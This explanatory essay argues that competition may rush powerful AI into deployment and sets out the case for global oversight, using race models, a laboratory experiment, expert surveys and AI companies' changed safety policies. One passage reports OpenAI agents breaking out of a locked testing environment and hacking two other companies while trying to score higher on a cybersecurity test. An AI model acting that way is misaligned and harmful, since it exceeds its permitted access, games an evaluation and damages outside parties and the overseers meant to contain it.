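# Rushed deployment of powerful AI: how it could destabilise markets and security, and the case for global oversight

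## What is a destabilising deployment, and what does the case for global oversight claim?

A destabilising deployment is the use of an AI system in a way that makes a market crash, a widespread outage or an armed conflict more likely or more severe. Some researchers, officials and AI executives fear that competition will produce such deployments, because a company or government that expects to lose by waiting may deploy a system before anyone knows it is safe. Many of them want global oversight, a loose term for international arrangements to monitor, test or restrict powerful AI systems. Proposals range from governments telling one another about accidents to binding limits on development.

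Most of the argument concerns frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models existing at a given time. A general-purpose model can draft a contract, write software and answer questions about chemistry, whereas older AI programs did a single job such as playing chess. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the science by more than 100 experts, describes how developers build a frontier model. They run an enormous collection of text, images and sound through it, which takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and then refine the result for particular uses. Training adjusts billions of numbers inside the model, without anyone writing down the rules it follows, and researchers often cannot trace how a given input leads to a given output. So developers cannot yet give a figure for how unlikely a specific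 failure is, as engineers can for a bridge.

An AI agent is a model with added software that gives it a memory, a web browser and control of a computer. The user states a goal in ordinary words, and the agent plans the steps and carries them out with little supervision. An agent told to cut a firm's computing bill might switch off idle machines, including one that the payroll needs on Friday. Unlike a chatbot's bad advice, which has no effect until a person follows it, an agent's mistake takes effect immediately. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) attributes the extra risk of agents to people having fewer chances to step in, and adds that errors can spread and grow when agents interact.

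### Where deployment happens

Deployment means putting an AI system to real use. The familiar case is public release, when a company opens a chatbot to anyone with a browser. A company may also sell access to clients that build the model into their own products, or it may use the system in-house.

In-house use is easy to overlook and may come to matter most. In *AI Behind Closed Doors*, Stix and colleagues (2025) expect AI companies to use their most advanced future systems internally first, mainly because AI could do the work of AI researchers, their scarcest and most valuable staff. A company that is ahead could then use its lead to get further ahead. According to *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026), companies also configure in-house systems differently from the ones customers see, give them privileged access and use them for higher-stakes work. Yet most legal duties begin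 only when a system is released to outsiders. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) explains that it is still unclear whether the AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, covers in-house use at all.

Armies deploy AI too. Annett and Giordano's *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power* discusses a plan by the US Department of War, as the defence department now calls itself, to run commercial language models such as Elon Musk's Grok across its classified and unclassified networks. Such a system could influence a military crisis without the public ever using it.

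An incident in July 2026 showed that an AI company's internal testing can harm other companies. OpenAI disclosed that its own agents had broken out of a locked testing environment, reached the open internet and hacked at least two other companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). The agents were trying to score higher on a cybersecurity test, so this was not strictly a deployment.

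### External harm, systemic risk and crisis stability

External harm is damage that falls on people other than those who chose to deploy the system. For example, when a household heats its home by burning damp wood, the neighbours breathe the smoke. Hugging Face suffered external harm in July. Economists call this a market failure, and Bengio and colleagues apply the idea to AI: a company's development costs don't include all the harm its product does to society, so the company has too little reason to spend money on preventing that harm. Lawsuits can make companies pay for some of it, but they work less well when victims cannot trace the damage to a particular design choice, or when the model's developer, the firm that built the application and the user can all blame one another.

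Systemic risk, in finance, is the risk that trouble in one part of the financial system spreads until the whole stops working properly. The everyday example is a bank run. Savers hear that one bank is short of cash and queue to withdraw their money. Savers at a sound bank across the street see the queue and start one of their own. To pay them, the second bank sells assets in a hurry, which lowers the value of the same assets at every other bank. (Writers on AI often use "systemic risk" for other things. Bengio and colleagues mean risks from the spread of AI through society, such as job losses, and the AI Act means large-scale harm from the most capable models. Neither needs to involve a bank.)

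Crisis stability is a condition in which neither side of a confrontation gains by striking first. An incentive to act first arises, for example, when a separating couple has a joint savings account that either can empty alone. Each has a reason to reach the bank before the other, even if both would rather split the money fairly, and the reason gets stronger when one sees the other getting ready to go out. Requiring both signatures for a withdrawal removes that incentive, even if the couple dislike each other as much as before. Armed states similarly fear losing their ability to fight back after a surprise attack.

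### Harmful systems and hasty ones

The case for oversight mostly concerns systems that are useful in some circumstances and dangerous in others. Other systems do harm by working as their makers intended. For example, another year of testing would not reduce the harm from an app whose only purpose is to make fake nude pictures of real people.

Timing is one such circumstance. A deployment comes too early if more testing would have exposed a fault, or if the people who must cope with the effects have had no time to prepare. A model that is good at finding security holes in software helps the software's owners if they get to use it first, but otherwise it helps attackers. Delaying a deployment does not guarantee that it will be safe, because tests miss some faults. Bengio and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers gave language models extra training to make them sound warm.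 The models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, yet they scored about as well on standard tests as more reliable models.

Scale also matters, because a fault that would be a nuisance in one firm is more serious if thousands of firms have built on the same model. Applications in healthcare, finance and education already rely on a small number of models, mostly American and Chinese, so one weakness can appear in all of these sectors at once. Repair is also awkward, because changing a shared model disrupts the work of the organisations that use it.

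The risk from a deployment also depends on what other systems are running. Ten banks might each install a well-tested trading system. If the ten systems have learned from similar data, they may all react to a piece of bad news in the same way and sell together. This is called herding, when many market participants make the same trade at the same time. Buying from ten different suppliers might not help much, because separately developed models seem to process information in similar ways. Each system works properly, so testing a single bank's system would not reveal the problem. Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, make the general point that this kind of harm does not require any one AI system to behave badly.

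These differences affect what a regulator could usefully do. A ban suits the fake-picture app, and a delay suits the model that finds security holes. Delay would do nothing for the ten banks, which need more varied systems or limits on how fast those systems can trade. Competition most directly affects when systems are deployed.

### Who is competing

Companies compete for customers and for investment. They need a lot of investment because training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, and Bengio and colleagues estimate that this cost has grown about 3.5 times a year since 2020. A company that holds a model back for more tests may lose customers to a less cautious rival, and investors may follow.

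States compete for security and for the economic strength that pays for it. China aims to lead the world in AI by 2030 and has a policy of "military-civil fusion", under which its armed forces draw on commercial technology. In the United States, a memo that the Department of War (2026) sent to its senior leaders in January restates a presidential policy of American "dominance" in AI. In the memo, Pete Hegseth, the department's head, told commanders that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", as quoted in Al Majalla's *From development to doctrine*. Alignment is the fit between what an AI system does and what people want it to do. Hegseth also ordered monthly reports on how quickly the department deploys AI, and described obstacles in testing and evaluation as "operational risks", according to Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers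 to Efficient AI Development*.

The commercial and military contests intensify each other. The same memo describes military AI as a race "fueled by the accelerating pace of commercial AI innovation", as quoted in GovCIO Media's *Hegseth Unveils ‘Wartime Footing’ for Military AI in Strategy Document*. Governments in turn put pressure on the companies they buy from, because a company that refuses their terms may lose the contract to a competitor. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, refused to let the Pentagon use its technology for domestic mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon then designated the company a supply-chain risk, and OpenAI and Google were reportedly negotiating to take up the arrangement Anthropic had turned down, according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*.

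Rivalry between states also gives companies a reason, or an excuse, to keep developing powerful AI. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, thinks AI companies should slow down. But in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) he rejects a full stop, partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. He has an obvious commercial interest in that conclusion, though it may still be right.

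In late 2025, Saeri, Graham and colleagues asked 272 AI experts to rate 24 risks over three rounds, sharing the experts' anonymous reasoning between rounds (*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). One risk was "competitive dynamics", a race among developers or states that makes them more likely to release unsafe systems. It tied for the highest average severity, at 3.49 out of 5. On average, the experts gave it a 16.6% chance of causing catastrophic harm within five years, such as more than a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, if organisations and governments carried on as usual. They also named finance and national security among the sectors most vulnerable across the 24 risks. The researchers stress that these figures summarise beliefs, and the panel had no record of past catastrophes to check them against.

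### The argument in five claims

The case for global oversight runs as follows.

1. Competition leads actors to deploy systems before they are safe. This is a claim about causes. It requires that a company or army would have waited longer, or tested more, if its rivals had been less close behind.
2. Some of these deployments destabilise markets or security. A rushed chatbot that gives bad recipes would not count. There has to be a route from the hasty deployment to a crash, an outage or a war.
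3. The harm crosses borders. Companies often deploy in one country what they built in another, and the damage may turn up in a third.
4. No company or state can prevent it alone. Whoever slows down by themselves loses ground, and the others carry on.
5. International oversight could prevent it, at an acceptable cost. Bengio and colleagues list some of the costs: lost national sovereignty, less room for countries to experiment with their own rules, and long negotiations between governments that want different things.

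Each of the five claims could fail separately. Fear of scandal might keep companies careful despite fierce competition. Hasty deployments might be common but do only local damage. The damage might be severe but confined to one country, whose own laws could deal with it. One state might control enough of the world's chips or leading companies to act without the others. Oversight might prove unworkable, or its drawbacks might outweigh its benefits. Suppose, for illustration, that each claim is 80% likely given the ones before it. The chance that all five hold is then 0.8 to the fifth power, or about 33%. Those odds could justify a light precaution against a large disaster, but a burdensome one would be harder to defend.

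The case for global oversight depends only partly on the first claim. If developers deploy unsafe systems out of ignorance, without pressure from rivals, the harm may still cross borders and international testing may still help. The case for limits on speed would be weaker, because it assumes that everyone is moving faster than they would like.

A weaker form of the fifth claim covers only shared information, such as incident reports, test results and warnings. Nobody has to slow down, so a government that joins gives up little if others cheat. The United States and China have taken a step in this direction with a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei applauds. His own plan, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), goes much further. He proposes independent evaluators inside each frontier company, then common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress among companies in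 democratic countries, and finally an attempt to coordinate with authoritarian governments, to the extent that anyone can verify compliance. Verification here means checking that a party keeps an agreement, without relying on trust.

The request in "Pacing the Frontier", an open letter of July 2026, falls between the two. More than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies, including senior executives, signed it (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). Pacing means deliberately slowing AI development or deployment so that safety work can keep up. The letter plainly states the fourth claim, that every company and every country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone (full text reprinted by the blogger thezvi in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*). The signatories asked the US government to support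 an international effort to develop the tools for a slowdown, but they did not ask for the slowdown itself. Dean Ball of OpenAI, who signed, wrote that he did not know whether or when slowing down might be necessary, and that having no plan for it would be negligent.

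## Why would anyone deploy a system they think too risky?

A developer may deploy a system it considers too risky because, if it waited, it would lose the market and a rival could still deploy something equally risky. Economists and political scientists study this problem with game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose. Their models can show what would have to be true for competition to make sensible people careless, but they are not evidence of how real companies behave. Small changes in the assumptions also change the results a good deal.

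### Two developers

Suppose two developers have each finished a similar model. Each must decide, without knowing the other's choice, whether to test for a few more months or ship now. A developer that ships alone gets $100 million from the market. If both ship or both test, they get $50 million each. Every untested product adds a 5% chance of a disaster that costs each developer $400 million in lost customers and new restrictions, whichever of them caused it, so each untested product costs each developer $20 million on average.

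The table gives one developer's expected payoff.

| | Rival tests | Rival ships |
|---|---|---|
| **Developer tests** | 50 | −20 |
| **Developer ships** | 80 | 10 |

The −20 goes to a developer that tests while its rival ships. It sells nothing and still bears its share of the risk.

If the rival tests, a developer earns 80 by shipping and 50 by testing. If the rival ships, the developer earns 10 by shipping and loses 20 by testing. Shipping is better by 30 either way, so both developers ship and get 10 each, though they would have got 50 each if both had tested. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, after a story about two suspects who each confess in the hope of a lighter sentence, and so both spend longer in prison than if they had kept quiet. Both developers ship even though they know the 5% figure and would prefer that nobody shipped.

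The developers would still ship even if the danger were considerably greater. If the disaster cost each developer 600, each untested product would cost each of them 30 on average. Two shippers would then expect to lose 10 each, but a developer that tested its product while the other shipped would expect to lose 30, so both would still ship. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn found the same effect in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (2026), which models firms racing towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do a wide range of mental work at least as well as people. Once there are enough firms, they race even though each expects AGI to leave it worse off. They do so "because other firms are racing," Dziuda says in the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*. A firm suffers from a catastrophe whether or not it took part,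 so it may as well try to win. This might explain why some AI executives warn of disaster while spending billions on the technology, although they may also believe their own company is the careful one.

Fear alone stops the two developers from shipping only when a disaster would cost each of them more than 1,000. Each developer's expected loss from its own product then exceeds the 50 it gains in sales by shipping.

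### Penalties and outsiders

Any penalty above 30 on each untested release also changes the outcome. With a fine of 31, a developer that ships alone gets 49, less than the 50 it would get by testing. If its rival ships, it gets −21 by shipping too and −20 by testing. Both therefore test, and neither pays the fine. Both should welcome the fine because it raises their payoffs from 10 to 50. Bueno de Mesquita concludes that companies' requests for regulation "need not be interpreted solely as acts of public-minded restraint," as quoted by the University of Chicago.

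A fine on only one developer works less well. That developer tests while the other ships, which cuts the chance of disaster from about 10% to 5%. But the payoff of the developer facing the fine falls from 10 to −20, while its rival's rises from 10 to 80. This disadvantage is the usual complaint against rules that bind only some developers.

Suppose each disaster also does 4,000 of damage to people outside the two firms, or 200 on average per untested product. A developer that ships an untested product then gains 30, while its rival loses 70 and outsiders lose 200. The rival's loss is 50 in sales and 20 from the added risk of disaster. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) separates these two parts of the incentive to race and adds a third, impatience, because a firm that values money now above money later has some reason to hurry even without a rival.

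A merger would remove the contest for sales, but the merged company would still ignore harm to outsiders. Suppose testing would cost it 60 in delayed sales, leaving it with 40 of a market worth 100. If it shipped one untested product instead, it would earn 60, which is the full 100 minus an expected disaster loss of 40 (20 from each original developer). It would therefore ship, and outsiders would still lose 200 on average, so some hasty deployments would happen even without competition. Liability would help with or without a merger. If courts made the original two developers pay a little over 15% of the damage they did to outsiders, each would expect to pay more than 30 per untested product, and both would test.

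### When trust is enough

If customers become wary of untested products, a developer that ships alone might get 40 instead of 80, with the other original figures unchanged. It then does better by testing if its rival tests (50 against 40), but still does better by shipping if its rival ships (10 against −20). Both testing and both shipping are therefore stable outcomes. Game theorists call this an assurance game, because each side will test if it feels sure that the other will.

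A developer should test if it thinks its rival is more than 75% likely to be testing. At exactly 75%, it expects a payoff of 32.5 from either choice. A published test result or a visit from a trusted inspector could therefore be enough to persuade it to test, without any fine. In the original game, the same evidence wouldn't help, because a developer that knows its rival is testing can ship without testing and take the whole market.

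*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) captures both games in a single model. Two firms choose at every moment how fast to develop their models, while safety research advances at a steady rate. Whenever the better model is ahead of safety research, there is some risk of a disaster that would permanently end both firms' profits, and the risk grows with the gap. Only racing is stable when the danger is low, and only pacing, where the leader pauses to let safety research catch up, is stable when it is high. At intermediate levels of danger, either can persist, as in the assurance game. Faster safety research makes pacing more likely, but even very fast safety research does not rule out a race.

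People who disagree about whether AI competition is a prisoner's dilemma mostly disagree about the payoffs, which nobody has measured. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) uses a two-country model to argue that self-interest could lead states to a moratorium on superintelligence, AI far more capable than any person. The blog post *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma* has sliders that let readers enter their own estimate of the chance of doom.

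Developers can also show restraint in a true prisoner's dilemma if they expect to meet again. Suppose each tests for as long as the other does, but ships without testing in every round after the first breach. With the original figures, a breach gains 30 once and loses 40 in every later round, so it is worthwhile only if the chance of another round is below about 43%. A series of modest releases therefore favours caution, as long as each side can see what the other did. If both believe that the next model will decide the race, neither expects a later round in which a breach could be punished.

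### "Racing to the precipice"

That last belief is the starting point of *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), an early model that many later ones extend or dispute. The model assumes that the first true AI will be so powerful that whoever builds it wins outright.

Each of *n* teams has a random capability *c* between 0 and a maximum µ, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). The team with the highest score, *c* − *s*, wins. Its AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. When µ is large, capability affects who wins more than safety does, because going from total safety to no precautions adds only 1 to a team's score. If capabilities range up to 10, that rarely changes the winner.

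A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. At *e* = 0 the team does not mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

The simplest case is one in which no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. All teams then choose the same *s*. Suppose one of them lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/µ, and winning instead of losing is worth *se* to it, so it gains ε*se*/µ. On the other side, it had a 1/*n* chance of winning anyway, and in that event it has made a disaster more likely by ε, which costs it ε/*n*. The teams stop cutting corners when gain and cost are equal:

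*s* = µ / (*en*), so the chance of disaster is 1 − µ / (*en*).

If µ is at least *en*, every team chooses total safety. This is a Nash equilibrium, meaning no team gains by changing its choice alone.

If each team knows only its own capability *x*, it chooses a safety level *s* = *x* / (*en* − *e* + 1), up to a maximum of 1. Weak teams take more risks because they are unlikely to win otherwise, while strong teams can be careful and still have a good chance of winning. If everyone knows everyone's capability, the strongest team wins, and its safety level is its lead over the runner-up divided by *e*, also capped at 1. A leader with a rival close behind takes almost no precautions, because if it took more, the rival would find it worthwhile to win by taking fewer.

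The next table gives the chance of disaster that follows from their formulas when µ is 2.

| | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| **2 teams, enmity 0.5** | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| **2 teams, enmity 1** | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| **5 teams, enmity 0.5** | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| **5 teams, enmity 1** | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Nobody knows the real values of µ and *e*, so these figures are useful for comparison, not as forecasts. Lower enmity never increases the risk. Adding teams usually does, with an exception when teams know only their own capability and skill matters a lot. With µ at 4 and enmity at 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk slightly, from 4.7% to 4.0%, because only weak teams take risks and the best of five is rarely weak.

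Oddly, the risk is lowest when teams know neither their own capabilities nor each other's. Armstrong and colleagues defended this case as realistic because AI researchers of the time knew what resources they had but not how hard the problem was. Developers now publish test scores with their releases, so the other two columns are probably closer to the present. Open knowledge is usually the riskier of those two, but with two teams and both µ and enmity at 0.5, the risk is 67% when each team knows about all the teams and 78% when each knows only about itself.

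### What rivals know about each other

The finding about information matters for oversight because several of the proposals would have developers or governments tell one another more. But the finding depends heavily on the assumption that the highest score always wins. *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds luck, so that a state with a lower score sometimes comes first. It also finds openness more dangerous than secrecy when small leads still decide the race and hostility is high. When luck plays a larger part, openness becomes safer than secrecy. Cutting corners then does less to improve a state's chance of winning, and states that know they are level become careful faster than states that have to guess their rivals' position. Openness also lets some rivals discover that they are far apart and can take fewer risks.

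They illustrate this with the missile race of the 1950s. The US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union had hundreds of long-range missiles, so the United States hurried to build its own. By 1961 it had 40, and learned that the Soviets had 4. Secrecy fed that race, but openness can also feed one. The Soviet Union's public launch of the Sputnik satellite in 1957 showed the Americans that the contest was close, and they sped up. Both are examples of haste, but they give little evidence about whether anyone skimped on safety.

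Fudenberg and Koh have a different reason to favour openness. A firm that can hide its progress until it deploys can build a larger lead before its rival responds, so it is more tempted to break an understanding to go slowly. Openness cannot have this benefit in Armstrong's model, because the teams choose once and never respond to one another. I expect real developers, who release new models every few months, to be more like Fudenberg and Koh's firms.

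Is a close race more dangerous than one with a clear leader? In the model of Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, two states can deploy a risky technology now or wait until they understand it better. If they are only moderately hostile, or the one behind is weak, it holds back unless it catches up. If they are very hostile and the one behind is fairly capable, it gambles on the risky version, and the shared danger falls if it catches up. (Volunteers in a laboratory race also took more risks when they were behind, according to Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*.)

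Stafford and colleagues also found that safety research can backfire. Suppose a disaster would cost each of the two developers 1,200, or 60 on average per untested product. That is more than the 50 in sales, so both test and there is no disaster. If researchers then cut the chance of disaster per untested product from 5% to 4%, the expected cost falls to 48, both developers ship without testing, and the overall chance of disaster rises from zero to about 8%. Had they cut the chance per product to 1%, the overall chance would be about 2%. Safety research still reduces the danger from developers who would have shipped untested products anyway, so this is not an argument against it in general.

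### More rivals, more danger?

Mattias Polborn, an economist at Vanderbilt University, has helped to produce opposite answers to this question. Polborn (2025), in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, assumes that every developer ends up with a product, that looser restrictions make a product stronger, and that the least restricted product sets the risk for everybody. Under these assumptions, a lone developer is safest, but two rivals are more dangerous than five. In his numerical example, the benefit of winning is only a tenth as large as the harm from a catastrophe. If a product's strength greatly affects who wins, his formula gives a 42% chance of catastrophe with two rivals and 32% with five, even in the safest stable outcome. With many rivals, a slightly stronger product seldom changes who wins, but a catastrophe is just as bad for each developer, so developers have less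 reason to loosen restrictions.

A year later, Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues found that more firms make the race more dangerous. In their model, firms want to reach AGI first and divide limited resources between speed and safety. As the number of firms grows, each puts a larger share into speed. The effect of more firms on safety therefore depends on whether developers are competing to have the strongest product or to reach AGI first, and a competition authority could not tell from theory alone whether a merger would make AI safer.

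Polborn also finds that the level of restrictions that can last depends only on the developer that values winning most. The other developers relax their restrictions to match, since keeping stricter ones would weaken their products without making anyone safer.

In the joint paper, a firm that convincingly commits to going slowly leads its rivals to slow down too, and all of them can gain. The same commitment would be ruinous in the two-developer game because those developers have an all-or-nothing choice, whereas firms that can adjust their speed by degrees have less reason to hurry when a rival slows down.

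### A single winner and the price of caution

Most of these results rest on two assumptions, that one competitor takes the prize and that caution costs speed.

The first is doubtful for companies, since several sell frontier models at once. If second place is still profitable, companies have less to fear from losing, which lowers Armstrong's *e* and reduces the risk. But when there are several deployers, any of them could cause a disaster. When Emery-Xu and colleagues let the loser's carelessness add to the danger, both sides cut their precautions further, because being careful still held each side back as much as before but made it less safe than it used to.

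Coming first can even be a disadvantage. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci show in *AI Safety and Competition* that firms may hold back to learn from a rival's experiments, so that competition produces too little deployment. They find premature deployment more likely when the firms' technologies are closely related.

Some safety work is also good for business, because a model that reliably does what its users ask is both safer and easier to sell. But months spent looking for rare, disastrous faults win few customers, so the race models fit that kind of work better.

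*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models a race in which the risk of carelessness can vary. Careless developers work *s* times as fast as careful ones but lose everything with probability *p*, and developers copy whoever is doing better. When the prize is large and near, *p* has two important thresholds. Below 1 − 1/*s*, developers do better as a group if all are careless, because the extra speed outweighs the setbacks. Above 1 − 1/(3*s*), setbacks are so common that caution spreads by itself. (The 3 appears because a careless developer wins the whole prize against a careful rival and half against a careless one, which adds up to three times the half and nothing that a careful developer wins against the same rivals.) Between the thresholds, carelessness spreads even though all developers would do better if all were careful.

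If careless developers are 1.5 times as fast, the thresholds are 33% and 78%. Han and colleagues conclude that regulation helps only between these thresholds, and that below the lower one it could do harm by holding back useful progress. But they measure welfare as the competitors' average payoff. Including heavy losses for outsiders, like the 4,000 in the earlier example, would justify regulation at much lower levels of risk. When the prize is far off, everyday earnings matter more than winning, and careful developers usually prevail.

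Making testing quicker helps less than one might hope. If carelessness made developers only 10% faster, the thresholds would be 9% and 70%, a wider range than before, because a developer that is barely ahead still wins the whole prize.

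## Does competition in fact make developers less careful?

AI companies say that competition has changed what they promise. Anthropic and OpenAI have both written into their safety policies that they may take fewer precautions if their rivals are careless. There is much less evidence that competition has also made them test less or release a model they would otherwise have held back. Researchers can't observe the same company with and without rivals, so they have tried laboratory experiments instead.

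### A race for two pounds

Fernández Domingos and Han ran an online game in which pairs of players acted as companies racing to develop a technology. They recruited 471 people through Prolific, a website for recruiting paid research participants, and analysed the choices of 338. In each round, both players chose at the same time between a safe step, which moved them forward by 1, and an unsafe step, which moved them forward by 1.5. The unsafe step also earned more points immediately, with 2.4 instead of 1 when the opponent chose the safe step and 2 instead of 0.6 when the opponent chose the unsafe one. After the fifth round, each round had a 20% chance of being the last. The player further ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and players who tied split them.

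Only players who won or tied risked a setback, which wiped out everything they had earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the share of the player's steps that were unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%. With a 60% maximum, for example, a winner who took unsafe steps half the time had a 30% chance of a setback.

The researchers registered their predictions in advance, so they could not find a pattern in the results and then claim to have expected it. They predicted that people would play more safely when the maximum was 90% than when it was 60%. They also predicted that a person's taste for risk, measured by a choice among six coin-flip gambles, would be related to how often they took unsafe steps. Neither prediction held. From the second round on, players chose the unsafe step 56% of the time under both maximums, and 64% of the time at 10%, a version the researchers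 added later.

The scoring may explain why the extra danger made so little difference. If both players take only safe steps in a race of nine rounds, the expected length, they tie and get 59 points each. The table shows what a player could expect from taking one unsafe step, or nine, against an opponent who takes only safe steps, and how often people in the experiment chose the unsafe step.

| Maximum risk | Expected points, one unsafe step | Expected points, nine unsafe steps | Unsafe choices in the experiment |
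|---|---|---|---|
| **10%** | 109 | 109 | 64% |
| **60%** | 103 | 49 | 56% |
| **90%** | 99 | 12 | 56% |

Always taking unsafe steps is ruinous at 90%, but a single unsafe step is well worth taking at any of the three levels if the opponent doesn't respond. If the opponent responds with an unsafe step, the two tie again, and at 90% each expects 54 points, less than the 59 from playing safe. A sensible player should therefore care a good deal about how the opponent will react.

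Players seemed to react to each other, according to an analysis that the researchers chose after seeing the results. After taking a safe step, players had about 1.9 times the odds of switching to an unsafe one if their opponent had just taken an unsafe step (a log-odds coefficient of 0.64). A player who would otherwise choose the unsafe step half the time would then choose it about 65% of the time. But in the kind of statistical model that the researchers had registered beforehand, the coefficient is only 0.28, which would mean about 57%, and it narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance. That model accounts for some pairs being more reckless than others throughout, which can otherwise look like players copying each other.

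The evidence about falling behind is weaker, although the paper's title mentions it first. Players who were further behind took more unsafe steps mainly when both players had just played safe, and this result is statistically significant only when the model also accounts for each player's opening move. Among players who had just taken an unsafe step, the estimates suggest that those ahead were more likely than those behind to take another.

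This paid game gives some support to the race models' assumptions about how people respond to a rival. It cannot show that competition made anyone careless, because every player had a rival. The unsafe step paid more in each round whatever the opponent did, so people playing alone might have taken it just as often. Adding a group without opponents would test this.

Companies could be more or less careful than the players. A developer may have its whole future at stake, which could make it more reckless than someone playing for £2. But it also has lawyers, a reputation and safety staff who may object, and these could make it more careful. The game also leaves out any harm that a setback could do to others.

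### What experts and large companies think

The Delphi survey by Saeri and colleagues, in which "competitive dynamics" tied for the highest severity of 24 risks, doesn't settle the question either. The definition given to the experts assumed that racing makes unsafe releases more likely, so they rated only how much harm would follow. Experts rated the severity of a risk only if they considered themselves knowledgeable about it, and people who study AI races may worry about them more than most. When all the experts picked their three greatest concerns from the full list, competitive dynamics did not make the top five.

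The survey is more useful on whether the problem can be reduced. The experts thought that practical, cost-effective measures by governments and companies would lower the chance of catastrophic harm from competitive dynamics within five years from about 17% to 7%, one of the largest drops for any of the risks. But the researchers deliberately left the measures vague, so one expert may have been thinking of a testing law and another of an international treaty.

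Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Unmitigated?*, searched 539 public documents from 200 of the world's largest listed companies for acknowledgements of the same 24 risks, and found that almost none of the companies acknowledged competitive dynamics. This is weak evidence of how the companies behave, because a company may recognise a risk and choose not to disclose it. The sample also excluded several leading AI developers because their shares were not publicly traded.

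### Anthropic's promise to pause

In March 2026, Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* reported that AI companies were weakening their safeguards in a race to be first. Its main example was Anthropic, which had just rewritten its safety policy. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that in the original 2023 policy, Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if its models became more dangerous before it had adequate protections. But the policy had always included a warning that Anthropic might revise key commitments if other developers did not keep similar ones.

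The third version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates the measures the company promises to take regardless of what others do from those it thinks the whole industry should take. Anthropic says it limited its promise to the first set because of its rivals. If one developer paused while others carried on, it argues, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. But the company also writes that this situation "has not yet arisen". It loosened the promise before any rival had forced the choice, because it expected competitive pressure to make the promise harmful.

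Anthropic still promises to delay a highly capable model in two situations. If it has a clear lead, it will wait until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, but only "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead" (quoted in Axios). If all the competitors with such models have strong safety measures, it will match those measures, delaying if necessary. It makes no such promise if a careless rival is close behind, which is when many formal models of AI races predict the most danger. Anthropic (2026) later clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks that appropriate, but this is much weaker than a commitment to pause.

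In its announcement of the new policy, Anthropic (2026) blamed not only competition but also a political climate hostile to regulation and the difficulty of telling when a model had become dangerous enough to need stronger protections. For example, its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. But the tests did not show that the risk was high, and laboratory studies took so long that more powerful models were available before the studies finished. Anthropic added that some of the protections it would eventually need might be impossible for one company to achieve.

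All of these problems would exist without competition. But a company with no rivals could wait until it had built a missing protection, which would only delay some revenue. Competition means a company loses much more by waiting, so I think Anthropic's explanation is credible. It also suits Anthropic, which can now keep releasing models without breaking a commitment.

Some parts of the new policy are stricter. Anthropic must publish a report on the risks of its models every three to six months, and outside experts must review the reports in some circumstances. Max Tegmark, founder of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of AI, was unimpressed. He told Axios that all the AI companies "succumb to the incentives" and that they had created the race themselves by resisting laws that would have bound everybody.

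### OpenAI's exception for careless rivals

OpenAI had made a similar change ten months earlier. In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), it wrote that it "may adjust our requirements" if another frontier developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. The conditions were that OpenAI would first confirm that the risks had really changed, announce any adjustment publicly, check that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the rival's.

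Suppose a rival's chatbot already gives anyone detailed help with hacking. If OpenAI's chatbot refuses the same requests, OpenAI loses some customers and the hackers use the rival's chatbot instead. But if every developer reasons this way, each can relax its rules a little after the last one did, always staying slightly stricter than the worst, and the general standard will fall. OpenAI's third condition is meant to prevent that, but OpenAI itself judges whether it has met the condition.

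There is also some evidence of shorter testing. The Decoder mentions reports that OpenAI had significantly shortened its safety reviews since GPT-4, its leading model of 2023. In its announcement, OpenAI said it could now improve models more often, sometimes without a major new training run, and had built automated tests to keep up, alongside slower examinations by experts. It did not cite rivals as a reason for faster tests. The length of a review alone doesn't show whether automated tests find as much as slow manual ones or miss something an expert would have noticed.

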